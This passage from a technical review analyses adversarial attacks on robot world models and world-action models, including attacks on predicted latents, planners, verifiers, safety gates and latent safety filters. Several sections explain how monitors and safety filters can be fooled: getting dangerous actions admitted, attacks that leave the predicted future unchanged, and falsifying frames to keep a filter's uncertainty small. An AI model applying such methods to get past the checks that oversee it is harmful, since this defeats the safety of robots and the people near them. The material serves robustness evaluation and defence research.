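These experiments don't rule out lasting effects from an attack designed to produce them. The losses in *ARB4WM* cover one frame at a time. Zhang and colleagues describe a "Temporal Enhancement Attack" whose loss covers several frames, so that a change to one frame has more influence on future decisions. Its effects might last longer than those of the sparse attacks above.

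### When a weak attack makes a component look sound

The ranking in *ARB4WM* is still useful for comparing attack methods at equal budgets. An evaluator with time for only two of the five losses should probably choose value suppression and policy entropy. But the ranking does not show that the latent state or the dynamics is more robust than the critic, since a loss can do little damage just because the search optimizes it poorly.

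There is a specific reason to suspect this for policy divergence and latent drift. Both losses compare the attacked agent with the clean one, so when the image is unaltered, both are at their minimum of zero and their gradients are also zero. The published algorithm starts from the unaltered image, so the gradient gives the search no initial direction. The attacks did work, so something must have supplied a direction, perhaps the random sampling of s. That direction may not have been a good one, especially for the single-step attack. A small random change to the starting image would avoid the problem.

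Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, show how much the settings of an attack can matter. Their system uses a language model to propose settings, including the attack algorithm, the pixel budget and the number of steps. It tests each proposal in full episodes, uses the results to improve the next proposals, and begins with settings that worked on similar tasks. The measure of damage is

normalized drop = (clean score − attacked score) / (|clean score| + 1)

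Against DreamerV3 on 26 Atari games, the average drop was 1.034, compared with 0.497 for a competing automated search and 0.446 for random search. On 20 control tasks, the drop was 0.682, compared with 0.319 and 0.352 respectively. Both baselines search for attacks rather than using one fixed, hand-tuned attack.

The Atari average depends heavily on one game, Private Eye, where the drop was 7.146. The drop can exceed 1 when the attacked score is negative. Without Private Eye, the averages are about 0.79 for WMAttack and 0.42 for the competing search. That difference is still large, but some of it may come from larger perturbations, because the budget was one of the settings. In 14 of the 26 games, the best attack used a budget of at least 20/255.

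The control tasks give clearer evidence because the best attack on each used 10/255. On the harder version of a task in which an arm reaches for a target, the two baselines produced drops of 0.093 and 0.064, while WMAttack produced a drop of 0.860. An evaluator who had stopped after either baseline would have called the agent robust. However, WMAttack took about twice as long on these tasks, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation.

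The same agent can appear robust or vulnerable depending on the attack algorithm. When Guo and colleagues attacked an agent that controls a running four-legged robot, one standard gradient method produced a performance drop of −0.02, meaning the robot did slightly better than without an attack. Two others produced drops of 0.64 and 0.93.

The strongest of these, PhysCond-WMA, takes its name from *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026). The original attack perturbs the physical-condition channels of a driving world model, whereas the version in WMAttack changes only camera images. Their threat models differ, so success with one is weak evidence about the other.

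Weak attacks can also make a defense look better than it is. *ARB4WM* applies JPEG compression, median filtering or random noise to each image before the agent receives it. Compression and filtering restored part of the lost performance when the attacker ignored them, but less when the attacker took them into account. Random noise lost less of its benefit, mainly because it had helped little to begin with. The defenses helped most when the robot slid a plate and least when it balanced a pole, perhaps because smoothing blurs the thin pole. All three defenses act before the encoder, so a recovery in performance cannot show which component the attack had disrupted.

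## What does changing the predicted latents directly reveal?

When a policy reads both the current image and the predicted latents, z, the image can affect the action directly or through z. A researcher who can write to z can change the second route and leave the first alone. No image attack can do this, whatever loss it optimizes. The researcher runs the robot under four conditions with the same kind of perturbation. The success rates below are invented for a worked example.

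| Condition | Image the policy reads | Prediction the policy reads | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | o | W(E(o), c) | 0.90 |
| Full image attack | o + δ | W(E(o + δ), c) | 0.10 |
| Attacked prediction only | o | W(E(o + δ), c) | 0.85 |
| Attacked image only | o + δ | W(E(o), c) | 0.80 |

The last two conditions require two versions of the prediction at every step. In LingBot-VA, for example, the researcher would keep two memories of earlier frames and actions, one with clean frames and one with attacked frames. The model would predict the next frames from each memory, starting from the same random noise. The action generator would then get its memory from one version and its prediction from the other. Both versions have to come from the robot's current scene, because a prediction recorded in an earlier clean episode would soon stop matching the scene.

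The swap needs no gradients, which is useful because Chen and colleagues found that some ways of storing z in a model's memory block the gradient. In those cases, they had to estimate the gradient using trial perturbations.

### Direct effects, indirect effects and interaction

Statisticians make the same comparisons in causal mediation analysis, where a treatment affects an outcome partly through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Robins and Greenland set out ways to separate the effect through the mediator from the rest of the effect in 1992, and Judea Pearl gave general definitions of both in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Here the perturbation is the treatment, z is the mediator and success is the outcome.

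The natural direct effect is the effect of the treatment when the mediator keeps the value it would have had without treatment. Here, that means attacking only the image. The natural indirect effect is the effect of giving the mediator the value it would have had under treatment, without applying the treatment itself. Here, that means attacking only the prediction. Medical researchers have to estimate both effects under assumptions, because no patient can be treated and untreated at once, but a researcher with a copy of a neural network can run both conditions.

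In the example, the losses are:

total = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80

direct path alone = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

imagination path alone = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

interaction = 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.65

Most of the damage comes from the combination of a bad view of the scene and a bad prediction. This robot copes when just one of them is bad but fails when both are.

The measured effect also depends on whether the experiment starts from the healthy system or the attacked one. Corrupting z in the healthy system lowers success by 0.05, which is 6% of the total loss. Restoring z in the attacked system raises success from 0.10 to 0.80, which is 88% of the total loss. Both figures are correct. Under Pearl's definitions, the total loss is the direct loss (0.10) plus the success regained by restoring the mediator, z (0.70). A claim that imagination "accounts for" some share of a failure is therefore hard to interpret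 unless the researcher states which comparison produced it.

A robot that fails if either path is bad would give the opposite pattern. If its success rate is 0.90 when both paths are clean and 0.10 otherwise, corrupting one path lowers the rate by 0.80, but repairing only one of two corrupted paths does not raise it. Running only the corruptions, or only the repairs, would mislead a researcher about one of these two robots.

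When Dai and colleagues repaired FastWAM-Joint, restoring the predicted future removed 12% of the attack's effect, and restoring the current features removed 99%. These shares add up to 111%, either because the paths interact or because restoring the current features also repairs part of the prediction. The overlap is small, so it doesn't change the conclusion that this attack worked mainly through the direct path.

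### Does attribution require an oracle attacker?

The four conditions show that Chen and colleagues go too far in claiming that imagination-specific attribution is "only possible under the oracle threat model". In the condition where only the prediction is attacked, the attacker changes only the image, and the evaluator passes the resulting z to a policy that reads the clean image. Attribution requires the evaluator to have experimental access to z, as anyone running their own copy of an open model does, but the attacker doesn't need that access.

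For some consumers of the prediction, it doesn't even require that. A safety gate that reads only z and the instruction has no direct path from the image to its decision, so an image attack can affect that decision only through the prediction. Comparing results with and without the attack is then enough, because every failure the attack causes runs through z. Whether the encoder or the predictor contributes more to those failures remains open. The claim is therefore weakest for such a gate and stronger for a policy like LaDi-WM's.

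If an oracle attack adds some η to z, leaves the image clean and makes the robot fail, it shows that a bad prediction can cause failure, but not that one caused the failure under a given image attack. The image attack may produce a z that is nothing like z + η. A researcher who wants to explain an image attack should therefore replace the clean z with the z which that attack produces.

Robot developers already alter predictions for purposes other than attack. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use Imagination*, tested a world-action model on a real two-armed robot, with 100 trials on each of five long tasks such as handing over a plate. They perturbed the near, middle or distant part of the predicted future and measured how often the robot completed each stage of the task. Perturbing the middle and distant parts did more harm while the robot was searching for an object or approaching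 it, whereas perturbing the near part did more harm during grasping, placing and handover.

They also compared the full model with a variant that chose actions without access to the predicted future. A larger share of that variant's failures came before contact with the object. This comparison is weaker evidence, because that share can rise even when the number of such failures does not. But the perturbation results suggest that a robot can depend on z for a few seconds and hardly at all for the rest of an episode. An attack on z at the wrong stage could then look harmless.

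### The null result on LingBot-VA

Chen and colleagues report the following closed-loop results for LingBot-VA, based on 143 to 190 episodes per condition:

| Condition | Budget | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.978 |
| "Oracle-attacked imagination" | 0.8 | 0.966 |
| Direct observation attack | 1.5 | 0.943 |

They conclude that corrupting the predicted latents has essentially no effect on a reactive policy's success rate. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is well within what chance could produce, and with this many episodes the true loss is unlikely to exceed about five points.

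The second row is harder to interpret because the paper gives no latent budget and no algorithm for attacking z directly. If Wang and colleagues are right that the attack changed z itself, the image was clean and 0.012 estimates the indirect effect. If the attack changed the image, as the published algorithm does, 0.012 is a total effect, and the two paths might have offset each other. Either way, the results for the other conditions are missing, so nobody can calculate the interaction. A policy like the invented one above would also look nearly immune if only z were corrupted.

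Another result in the same experiment casts doubt on the strength of these attacks. At budgets of 0.8 to 1.2, random noise reduced success to zero, while an adversarial perturbation reused across scenes left it between 0.83 and 1.0. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the adversarial perturbation is less harmful. But noise of that size also fits within a budget of 1.5, so an attacker with that budget could have used it to reduce success to zero. The 0.943 is therefore far from the worst result such an attacker could cause, and it is weak evidence of robustness.

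The adversarial perturbation may also have been much smaller overall than the noise, even at the same budget. Chen and colleagues give a size of 21.25 for one reusable perturbation but don't name the norm. If this is its Euclidean length, changing every value in even a 128-by-128 color image by 0.8 would produce a perturbation about eight times as long.

Later work makes it hard to call this policy robust. An attack by Dai and colleagues left LingBot-VA succeeding in at most 11% of episodes on any LIBERO suite. It used a pixel budget 25 to 50 times smaller than 0.8, depending on the pixel scale, and worked mostly by changing the predicted future. The two studies may have used different checkpoints, but LingBot-VA evidently acts on its predictions, and some wrong predictions make it fail. Chen and colleagues' attack moved z a long way in a direction the policy could tolerate.

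LingBot-VA's training on noisy frames is a likely reason for that tolerance. Its developers, Li and colleagues, mixed in random noise in half of the training cases, in proportions up to one half. In a high-dimensional space, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any given latent. If the two are also about equally long, an even mixture has a cosine of 0.71 with the original, which is a corruption of 0.29 on the scale that Chen and colleagues use. Their image attack reached 0.27 at a budget of 0.2 and 0.47 at a budget of 0.8. The action generator had therefore learned to cope with a corruption of about 0.27, provided that it resembled random noise.

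The null result may also be specific to familiar tasks. *iWAM* (2026) reports that Fast-WAM, which makes no prediction at run time, matches a variant that predicts the future before acting when the tasks are like those in training, but does much worse than that variant on unseen tasks and environments. LIBERO policies are tested on the tasks they were trained on, so z may matter least there.

A loss averaged over ten tasks is also a poor guide to any one of them. Yuan and colleagues trained one variant without run-time predictions and another with jointly generated predictions. In the clean RoboTwin scenes, the two differ by about one point overall, but the variant without predictions opened a microwave in 62% of trials and the other in only 3%. These policies were trained separately, so the gap may have nothing to do with reading z.

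### Zero transfer on RynnVLA-002

The action module that Cen and colleagues built for RynnVLA-002 takes no predicted image as input, so changing the prediction leaves the action unchanged, and the indirect effect is zero by design.

An image attack aimed at the prediction can also disturb the action, because the network computes both with the same weights. Chen and colleagues compared the direction in pixel space that most changes the prediction with the one that most changes the action. The absolute cosine between the two was 0.31, which they describe as 534 times the value for random directions. This ratio makes the overlap seem larger than it is, because random directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. A cosine of 0.31 still means an angle of about 72 degrees.

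They then computed a perturbation against one checkpoint's predictions and applied it to a second checkpoint that controlled the robot. Success stayed at 100%, the same as with random noise and with no attack. A direct attack on the second checkpoint's actions reduced success to 0%. If these runs used 20 episodes each, as the paper's general setup states, the true success rate under the transferred attack could be as low as about 84%.

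Chen and colleagues call this zero transfer and cite it as a reason to move to the oracle threat model. However, the attack both targeted the prediction instead of the action and had to transfer to a different set of weights. A perturbation aimed at the first checkpoint's *actions* might also have failed on the second, and without that run we can't tell whether the new target or the new weights caused the failure. RynnVLA-002 is more useful for checking a researcher's procedure for writing z, which has a bug if it changes this robot's movements.

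### Latents that no image produces

The main objection to setting z directly is that the new value may lie outside the reachable set, meaning that no permitted image could produce it. The policy may then do something it would never do in use, and the researcher would learn how the policy responds to impossible inputs.

Interpretability researchers have studied this problem closely, mostly in language models. Their standard tool is activation patching, in which they replace part of a network's internal state with values from another run and observe the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed how patching can create an effect that the network never produces on its own. Suppose the state consists of two numbers. The first is 0 for one input and 2 for another, but the next layer ignores it. The next layer responds to the second number, but that number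 is 0 for every input. Replacing the whole state (0, 0) with (2, 0) therefore doesn't change the output. If the researcher patches only along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers rise equally, the state becomes (1, 1). The output then changes because the second number is 1, a value it doesn't take for any input without patching.

The effect also occurs in trained networks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in one layer of a language model. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer had a small opposite effect (−8%). Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful, and researchers still dispute how often they mislead.

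Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching often produces unnatural states even when every patched value comes from a natural state. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disk of radius r centered at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disk, about 1.41r from its center. They call this kind of divergence harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways that natural inputs do not activate.

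The same problem affects the four conditions at the start of this section. The attacked z is reachable because an actual image produced it, but the combination of a clean image and an attacked z generally is not, because a single image has to produce both. A policy might receive an image with a cup on the left and a prediction with the cup on the right, and freeze because its training never included such a conflict. The researcher would then blame the false prediction for harm caused by the disagreement. One check is to replace the attacked z with a mismatched prediction computed from a clean frame, such as one taken a second earlier. If that lowers success as much as the attacked z does, the disagreement is probably the cause.

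Measuring how far the written z lies from natural ones may not reliably show which cases to discard. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this approach by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on ordinary prompts, and switching them off shows which interventions relied on them. Among interventions that gave the intended answer, two common distance measures were poor at identifying those that used a planted pathway. The probability that a measure ranked such a case as farther from natural states than a genuine one never exceeded 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. On one of the two tasks it was below 0.5 in every model, meaning that the interventions that used a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

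Liu and Chen got better results from a test further along the network. They forced later units back into the range they occupy in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range. On the three larger models, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

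Optimizing the intervention makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained an intervention for the same task on models with pathways that pushed units out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. An oracle attacker who runs gradient descent on η is also optimizing an intervention, so the strongest latent attacks may be the least informative about how a policy normally works. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. The figure was about 30% in one setting with an unmodified Qwen model, and robot policies may differ from all of these models.

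Grant and colleagues stress that how much this objection matters depends on the claim. If an attacker can write to z, for instance over an unprotected link, every harmful behavior they can trigger counts, and a hidden pathway is a vulnerability. The objection applies when a researcher uses a latent attack to explain an image attack or to describe how the policy ordinarily uses its predictions.

### Matched controls in V-JEPA 2

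Intervening on a video model's latents can provide fairly strong evidence. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* examines the encoder of V-JEPA 2, a joint-embedding video model, using 400 synthetic clips of motion in eight directions. The researchers located the part of the latent space that encodes the direction of motion, then removed it and compared the damage with that caused by four matched controls. At layer 7 of 24, the effect was 43 times that of removing random directions in the latent space. On real videos, the ratio was 5.3.

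A fair control has to remove as many dimensions as the identified part occupies, which is 57% of the latent dimensions, or about 580 of 1,024, because removing that much of any representation would probably do some damage. The drop from 43 to 5.3 shows that results on clean synthetic clips can overstate what happens with ordinary camera images.

The study changes the encoding of a clip the model received, so it doesn't test an attack on the predicted latents z, and no planner or robot acts on the result. It shows that the encoder uses this information, but a test of z would have to change the predictor's output and measure how that affects a decision.

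### What a test of z has to specify

Where a researcher intervenes in the model can determine the result. In the V-JEPA 2 study, a simple readout recovered the direction of motion with 96% accuracy by layer 4. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, by contrast, reports that direction becomes readable only at a sharp transition at intermediate depth. Different stimuli and readouts may explain the discrepancy, but two researchers who intervene at "the latent" could be changing different things. Many world-action models also generate the future and the action together over several rounds, with a different value of z in each round, so the researcher has to say whether they changed all of these values or only the last.

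A latent budget also needs a norm and a scale. One option is to state ρ as a fraction of the typical distance between predictions for two unrelated scenes, which makes budgets roughly comparable across models.

The random control should be as large as the attack by whatever measure of size affects the component that uses the latents, and an equal maximum change doesn't ensure this. Gradient methods that step by sign tend to push many values to the limit, whereas noise drawn uniformly between −ρ and ρ has only about 58% of the Euclidean length of a change that sits at the limit everywhere. Rescaling the noise to the same length as the attack removes this difference. Even then, random noise is easy to handle for a policy like LingBot-VA's, which trained on noisy latents. A harder control would substitute the z from another natural scene, at the same distance from the original z as the attacked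 one.

The safest target is a z that some permitted image has already produced. To test a different z, the researcher can search for an image that leads to it and report how close the search came. If the search fails, the result may apply only to an attacker who can write to z.

Finally, the outcome should be what the robot does over whole episodes. Chen and colleagues caution that a shifted cosine or a flipped verifier is not a task failure. However, measuring success takes many episodes. With 20 episodes per condition, the 95% margin on the invented interaction of 0.65 would be about ±0.30, which is enough to show that the interaction exists. The loss of 0.05 through the imagination path would have a margin of ±0.20 and could easily be zero. Narrowing that margin to ±0.05 would take about 330 episodes per condition, or fewer if each set of four runs starts from the same initial scene.

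## How are these threat models used to test robot planners, verifiers and safety gates?

Closed-loop success is a sensible measure of harm for a policy but a poor one for a safety gate. A gate that blocks every movement causes no accidents, but it also keeps the robot from ever completing a task. One that allows every movement looks harmless until the policy proposes something dangerous. Chen and colleagues therefore measure harm by whether the planner, verifier or gate made a wrong decision, whatever the robot did next.

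| Consumer | What it reads | Harmful decision | Attacks tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | One z per candidate action sequence, and a goal or reward estimate | Selects a worse plan | Changes to the camera image or goal image |
| Verifier | z, usually with the instruction | Accepts a false future or rejects a true one | Changes to the camera image |
| Safety gate | z for the coming movement | Blocks a safe action or admits an unsafe one | Changes to the camera image, which led to blocking |

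Evaluating a safety gate requires two error rates: the share of hazardous actions it accepts and the share of safe actions it refuses. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures both. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes the rate of "predicted-safe but actually unsafe" executions as the main measure. An error rate can look very different depending on whether the dangerous actions admitted are divided by all dangerous actions or by all admitted actions. If a gate checks 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and admits 10 of the dangerous ones and all of the safe ones, it has missed half the dangerous actions, but only about 1% of the actions it admitted were dangerous.

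Liu and colleagues also argue for testing the gate separately from the policy it protects. In their hypothetical example, someone puts an adversarial sticker near a glass door. From the corrupted view, the gate's world model predicts no obstacle for three seconds, and the gate approves a path into the door, even though the policy may be no easier to fool than before. Their survey describes attacks on the gate's view of the present, its dynamics, its rules and its confidence, but reports no experiments.

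### When a planner picks the wrong plan

Counting how often an attack changes a planner's choice can exaggerate the harm, because two candidates may be equally good. Regret is more informative:

regret = c(a_attacked) − c(a_clean)

Here c is the true cost of executing a plan, a_attacked is the plan the planner selects under attack, and a_clean is the plan it selects without the attack. Chen and colleagues' LaDi-WM experiment measured only task success, so it gives no figure for either quantity.

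To make a planner choose badly, an attacker has to change the ranking of the candidates, not just their scores. Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026) designed an image patch to do this in *TRAP*, after observing that a few high-scoring imagined futures dominate the planner's decision. The patch changes neither the weights nor the training data, so it is an observation-space attack, although they call it a backdoor. It substantially reduced the performance of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Changed rankings can explain the failures of TD-MPC2, which compares futures while acting, but not those of DreamerV3, whose actor picks actions without comparing futures at run time.

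### Planners that find the model's errors themselves

A planner can also choose a bad plan when nobody is attacking it. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, compare planning to an attack on an image classifier. The attacker searches for pixels that produce a chosen label, and the planner searches for actions that produce a predicted future close to the goal. The predicted cost of an action sequence a can be written as

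ĉ(a) = c(a) + e(a)

where e is the model's error. A search for the lowest ĉ favors plans that really are good, but also plans that the model overrates. Tian and colleagues use the word "adversarial" for a plan that succeeds in the model's prediction but fails when the agent carries it out.

In their main tests, Tian and colleagues used DINO-WM on 148 problems in Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, and LeWorldModel on 200 problems each in Cube and TwoRoom. They planned with the cross-entropy method (CEM) at its released settings of 30 iterations with 300 sampled action sequences each. Each plan covered 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicted one latent state per block. The released software executes only the last plan, but they executed the current plan after every iteration, always from the same starting state.

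On Wall, the plan after 11 iterations solved 56% of the problems, compared with 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The declines on the other tasks were smaller, from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom.

The adversarial rate is the share of problems solved at some iteration that the final plan fails. Tian and colleagues measured it for thirteen combinations, some of them with MPPI, a planner that also works by sampling action sequences:

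| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, of those solved at some iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWorldModel | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWorldModel | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWorldModel | 16% | 25 of 152 |
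| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Push-T | CEM with LeWorldModel | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWorldModel | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWorldModel | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| Push-T | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| Push-T | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The rate counts every problem that the planner solved even briefly, which makes the loss look larger than a comparison of two iterations would. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some point, but only about 83 at its best single iteration and 58 at the end. The net loss was therefore about 25 problems when measured from the best iteration, compared with 64 when counting every problem solved at any point.

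The worst cases were also caused by a mismatch in the Wall training data, where the agent moves twice as far in the images as in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and the planner exploited the mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. Fine-tuning on corrected positions reduced CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. No such explanation is available for Cube, where only 3% of the planned actions were outside the range of the training data, and limiting actions to that range left the rate at 16%.

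The predictions gave little indication that a plan would fail. Tian and colleagues measured how well various scores separated failing plans from successful ones, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one. Chance is 0.5, and the predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Nearly all the adversarial plans ended in a predicted state that was false but on-manifold, meaning it was as close to the training data as a real frame.

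Replanning reduces the problem. The released protocol for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse, and CEM solved 88% of the problems with its second plan. On Cube, CEM with replanning solved 70%. Adding a penalty for plans whose actions did not match their predicted states raised this to 81%, so replanning had not removed all the harm.

The model's prediction error for each candidate acts as an η in the oracle threat model, although nobody chose it, and the search tends to pick a candidate whose error makes it look better than it is. An evaluator who attacks a planner therefore needs its failure rate without an attack, for the same search length and replanning schedule. Otherwise, the evaluator will blame the attack for failures that the planner causes by itself.

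### What the two verifier results measure

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 robot verifiers and finds a trade-off between credibility and the resources required. Scores derived from signals inside the model take the fewest resources to obtain, but they describe the model and relate only indirectly to the task.

Chen and colleagues' *fidelity verifier* is such a score. It rejects LingBot-VA's predicted future as untrustworthy when

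cos(z_obs, z) < τ

where z_obs is the prediction under attack and z is the clean one. The image attack flipped the verdict in 100% of cases at ε = 0.1 with τ = 0.9, and again at ε = 0.2 with τ = 0.8. Random noise never flipped it.

This result is largely circular, because the attack minimizes the same cosine that the verifier compares with its threshold. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the flips are "partly by construction". The result also depends on the threshold, since the average cosine at ε = 0.1 was 0.803, which would have passed with τ = 0.8.

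A more basic problem with counting these flips as harm is that the prediction was corrupt, so the verifier was right to reject it. The rejection does harm only if it stops a robot that would have been fine. A robot also couldn't use this verifier in practice, because the verifier has to compare the prediction with a clean one, and a robot under attack has no clean image from which to compute it.

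The second verifier is a classifier independent of the attack's objective. It compares a predicted future with a typical clean one for each task and picks the task with the closest match. It made no errors on clean predictions or with random noise, but it named the wrong task in 12% of cases under attack. If this test used eight cases, as the accompanying results suggest, 12% is a single error, so the difference from random noise could easily be due to chance.

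The low figure doesn't show that the classifier is robust, because the attack was not optimized against it. The classifier also only picks the task that a prediction most resembles, so a smeared prediction of a tabletop can still match the right task while hiding a collision. Chen and colleagues tried a verifier based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but found it unreliable at the resolution of the decoded frames.

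Wan and colleagues identify three ways researchers validate a verifier: they compare its scores with human labels, measure the performance of a policy trained on those scores, or search for inputs that it scores wrongly. An attack on a verifier is the third kind of test, but it needs a reference other than the verifier's own score to show that the score is wrong. For a robot, that reference could be a person's judgment of the predicted future or the outcome of the actual movement.

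### The safety-gate test

Chen and colleagues tested a gate that uses the world model's denoiser, the network that turns noise into a predicted future, to score how unnatural a prediction looks. A pilot with N = 3 suggested that attacks would make the robot's effective success collapse, with a gate AUC of 1.00. The full test, with N = 179, gave an AUC of 0.771 and a drop in effective success of 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the gate's false-positive rate. They therefore downgraded their claim to a mild but statistically significant loss of availability, meaning that the gate stops the robot when it could have worked.

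They don't define effective success. The natural reading is the share of episodes that the gate allows and the robot completes. In that case,

drop ≈ success without a gate × (alarm rate under attack − alarm rate without attack)

The published figures fit this reading well. If the gate's scores for clean and attacked predictions follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.771 means the two alarm rates can differ by at most 0.40. LingBot-VA succeeds in about 97% of episodes, so the maximum drop is 0.39.

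On this reading, the attack causes harm by triggering the alarm, so a more sensitive gate makes the loss worse. A perfect detector, with an AUC of 1.00, would stop every attacked episode, which would explain the collapse in the pilot. An alarm is a mistake only if the robot would have succeeded without it. Chen and colleagues treat the alarms as needless because their policy mostly succeeded with corrupted predictions, but many of the same alarms would have been justified against the stronger attack by Dai and colleagues.

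Chen and colleagues tested only one of the two ways a gate can fail. They did not test whether an attacker could get a dangerous action admitted. The gate they tested checks whether a prediction looks natural, whereas the gate in their threat model predicts success or collision. They describe the gate test as a probe of decisions. Of the three consumers, they ran only the planner end to end, with the robot acting on its choices.

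### Why a safe-looking future cannot certify the action

*BadWAM* (Li and colleagues, July 2026) examines the converse case. Its attacks target the robot's action, and one version is designed to leave the predicted future unchanged. The most quoted result is a fall in task success from 96.5% to 43.1%, but the model attacked in that test predicts no future at run time, so a monitor would have no prediction to inspect.

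The two models that predict a future succeeded in 63.0% and 67.0% of episodes when the attack also tried to preserve the prediction. With random noise of the same maximum size, they succeeded in 71.0% and 75.2%, so the attack lowered success by only about eight points more than noise did. Predicted futures stayed closer to the clean ones than under the unrestricted attack on 39 of 40 tasks, but only slightly on average. Li and colleagues did not run a monitor, so it is unknown whether one would have detected the attack. The attack by Dai and colleagues is stronger evidence that a robot can fail while its predicted future changes little, because it changed one model's predicted future less than noise did and still made the robot fail almost every time.

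The argument against relying on such a monitor doesn't depend on these numbers. If a safe action and a dangerous action can both accompany the same z and instruction c, a gate G(z, c) that reads only those inputs has to admit both or block both. Its approval therefore cannot show that an action is safe, however robust the gate is to attacks on z.

A verifier can avoid this by using more inputs. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) describes one that runs after the robot has carried out part of a planned movement. It computes a score from the latest camera image, the remaining actions, the predicted frames and the instruction, and the robot replans if the score is too low. According to *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026), most world-action models that condition actions on a predicted future don't use the prediction again after generating the actions.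 The verifier's check comes too late to prevent the first part of a bad movement, and an attacker who alters every camera frame also alters the latest image.

### Latent safety filters

A latent safety filter is a gate with a backup policy. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the design for failures that are easy to see but hard to define in equations, such as spilling candy from an open bag. They train a classifier, ℓ(z), that is negative when a latent state shows a failure. They then learn a value function inside the world model:

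V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) }

where z′ is the latent state predicted after action a. A negative V means that the model expects a failure whatever the robot does next. When the value falls below a threshold, a safety policy takes over from the robot's usual one. In their tests, the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an imitation-learned policy alone.

Nakamura and colleagues note that any assurance holds only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The filter can therefore be wrong even without an attacker. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows an imagined rollout in which the robot enters unfamiliar conditions and then jumps from a failure region to a safe place. A filter trained on such rollouts overestimates the robot's safety.

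The oracle threat model applies directly to a filter that evaluates the predicted next state, ẑ. An attacker who adds η to ẑ can make the filter admit a dangerous action by raising V(ẑ + η) above the threshold, or block a safe one by pushing the value below the threshold.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a filter that carries out much the same search as a precaution. Instead of V(ẑ), it uses the lowest value in a ball around the prediction:

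V̄(ẑ) = min V(z), over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

The radius q grows when recent predictions have differed from the encoded observations, up to a fixed limit. The filter uses projected gradient descent to search a ball of radius q around the prediction, as the oracle attacker does with ρ = q. If an attacker shifts ẑ by no more than q, the ball around the shifted prediction still contains the original ẑ, so the filter's value cannot exceed V(ẑ), provided the search finds the minimum. This makes it harder for an attacker to get dangerous actions admitted, but does not stop an attacker from blocking safe ones.

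Cao and Bansal tested natural errors and shifts in conditions, not attacks. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. It crashed under two earlier adaptive filters because they detected too little of the problem. One relied on disagreement among several predictors, but these all made similar mistakes. The other relied on the consistency of a value function learned from the same wrong model. In some of the 480 runs with a real robot arm, the world model received delayed images. With those delays, the best earlier filter rescued half as many failing runs as the new filter.

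Of these tests, delayed images are the closest to an image attack, because the filter receives a natural-looking but false view. A deliberate attacker could do more harm by falsifying successive frames to agree with the model's predictions, which would keep both the measured error and q small.

Statistical calibration doesn't cover a deliberate attacker. Mootz and colleagues set the thresholds of three filters so that each would accept about 2% of hazardous actions, then tested them in a maze with a block that appeared only in the camera images. A filter that used the planner's latent accepted 1.8% of all hazardous actions but 15.3% of those made hazardous by the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, it never distinguished the safe scene from the hazardous one. A filter with a separate encoder, trained on safety labels, accepted 2.9% of the actions made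 hazardous by the block and distinguished the scenes in 86% of pairs. It also refused fewer safe actions, 16.1% compared with 30.2%.

The 2% bound applies only to hazards that resemble the calibration data, and an attacker can choose one that doesn't. An attacker who knew the first filter's weakness could put a block in the robot's way without altering a pixel or a latent.

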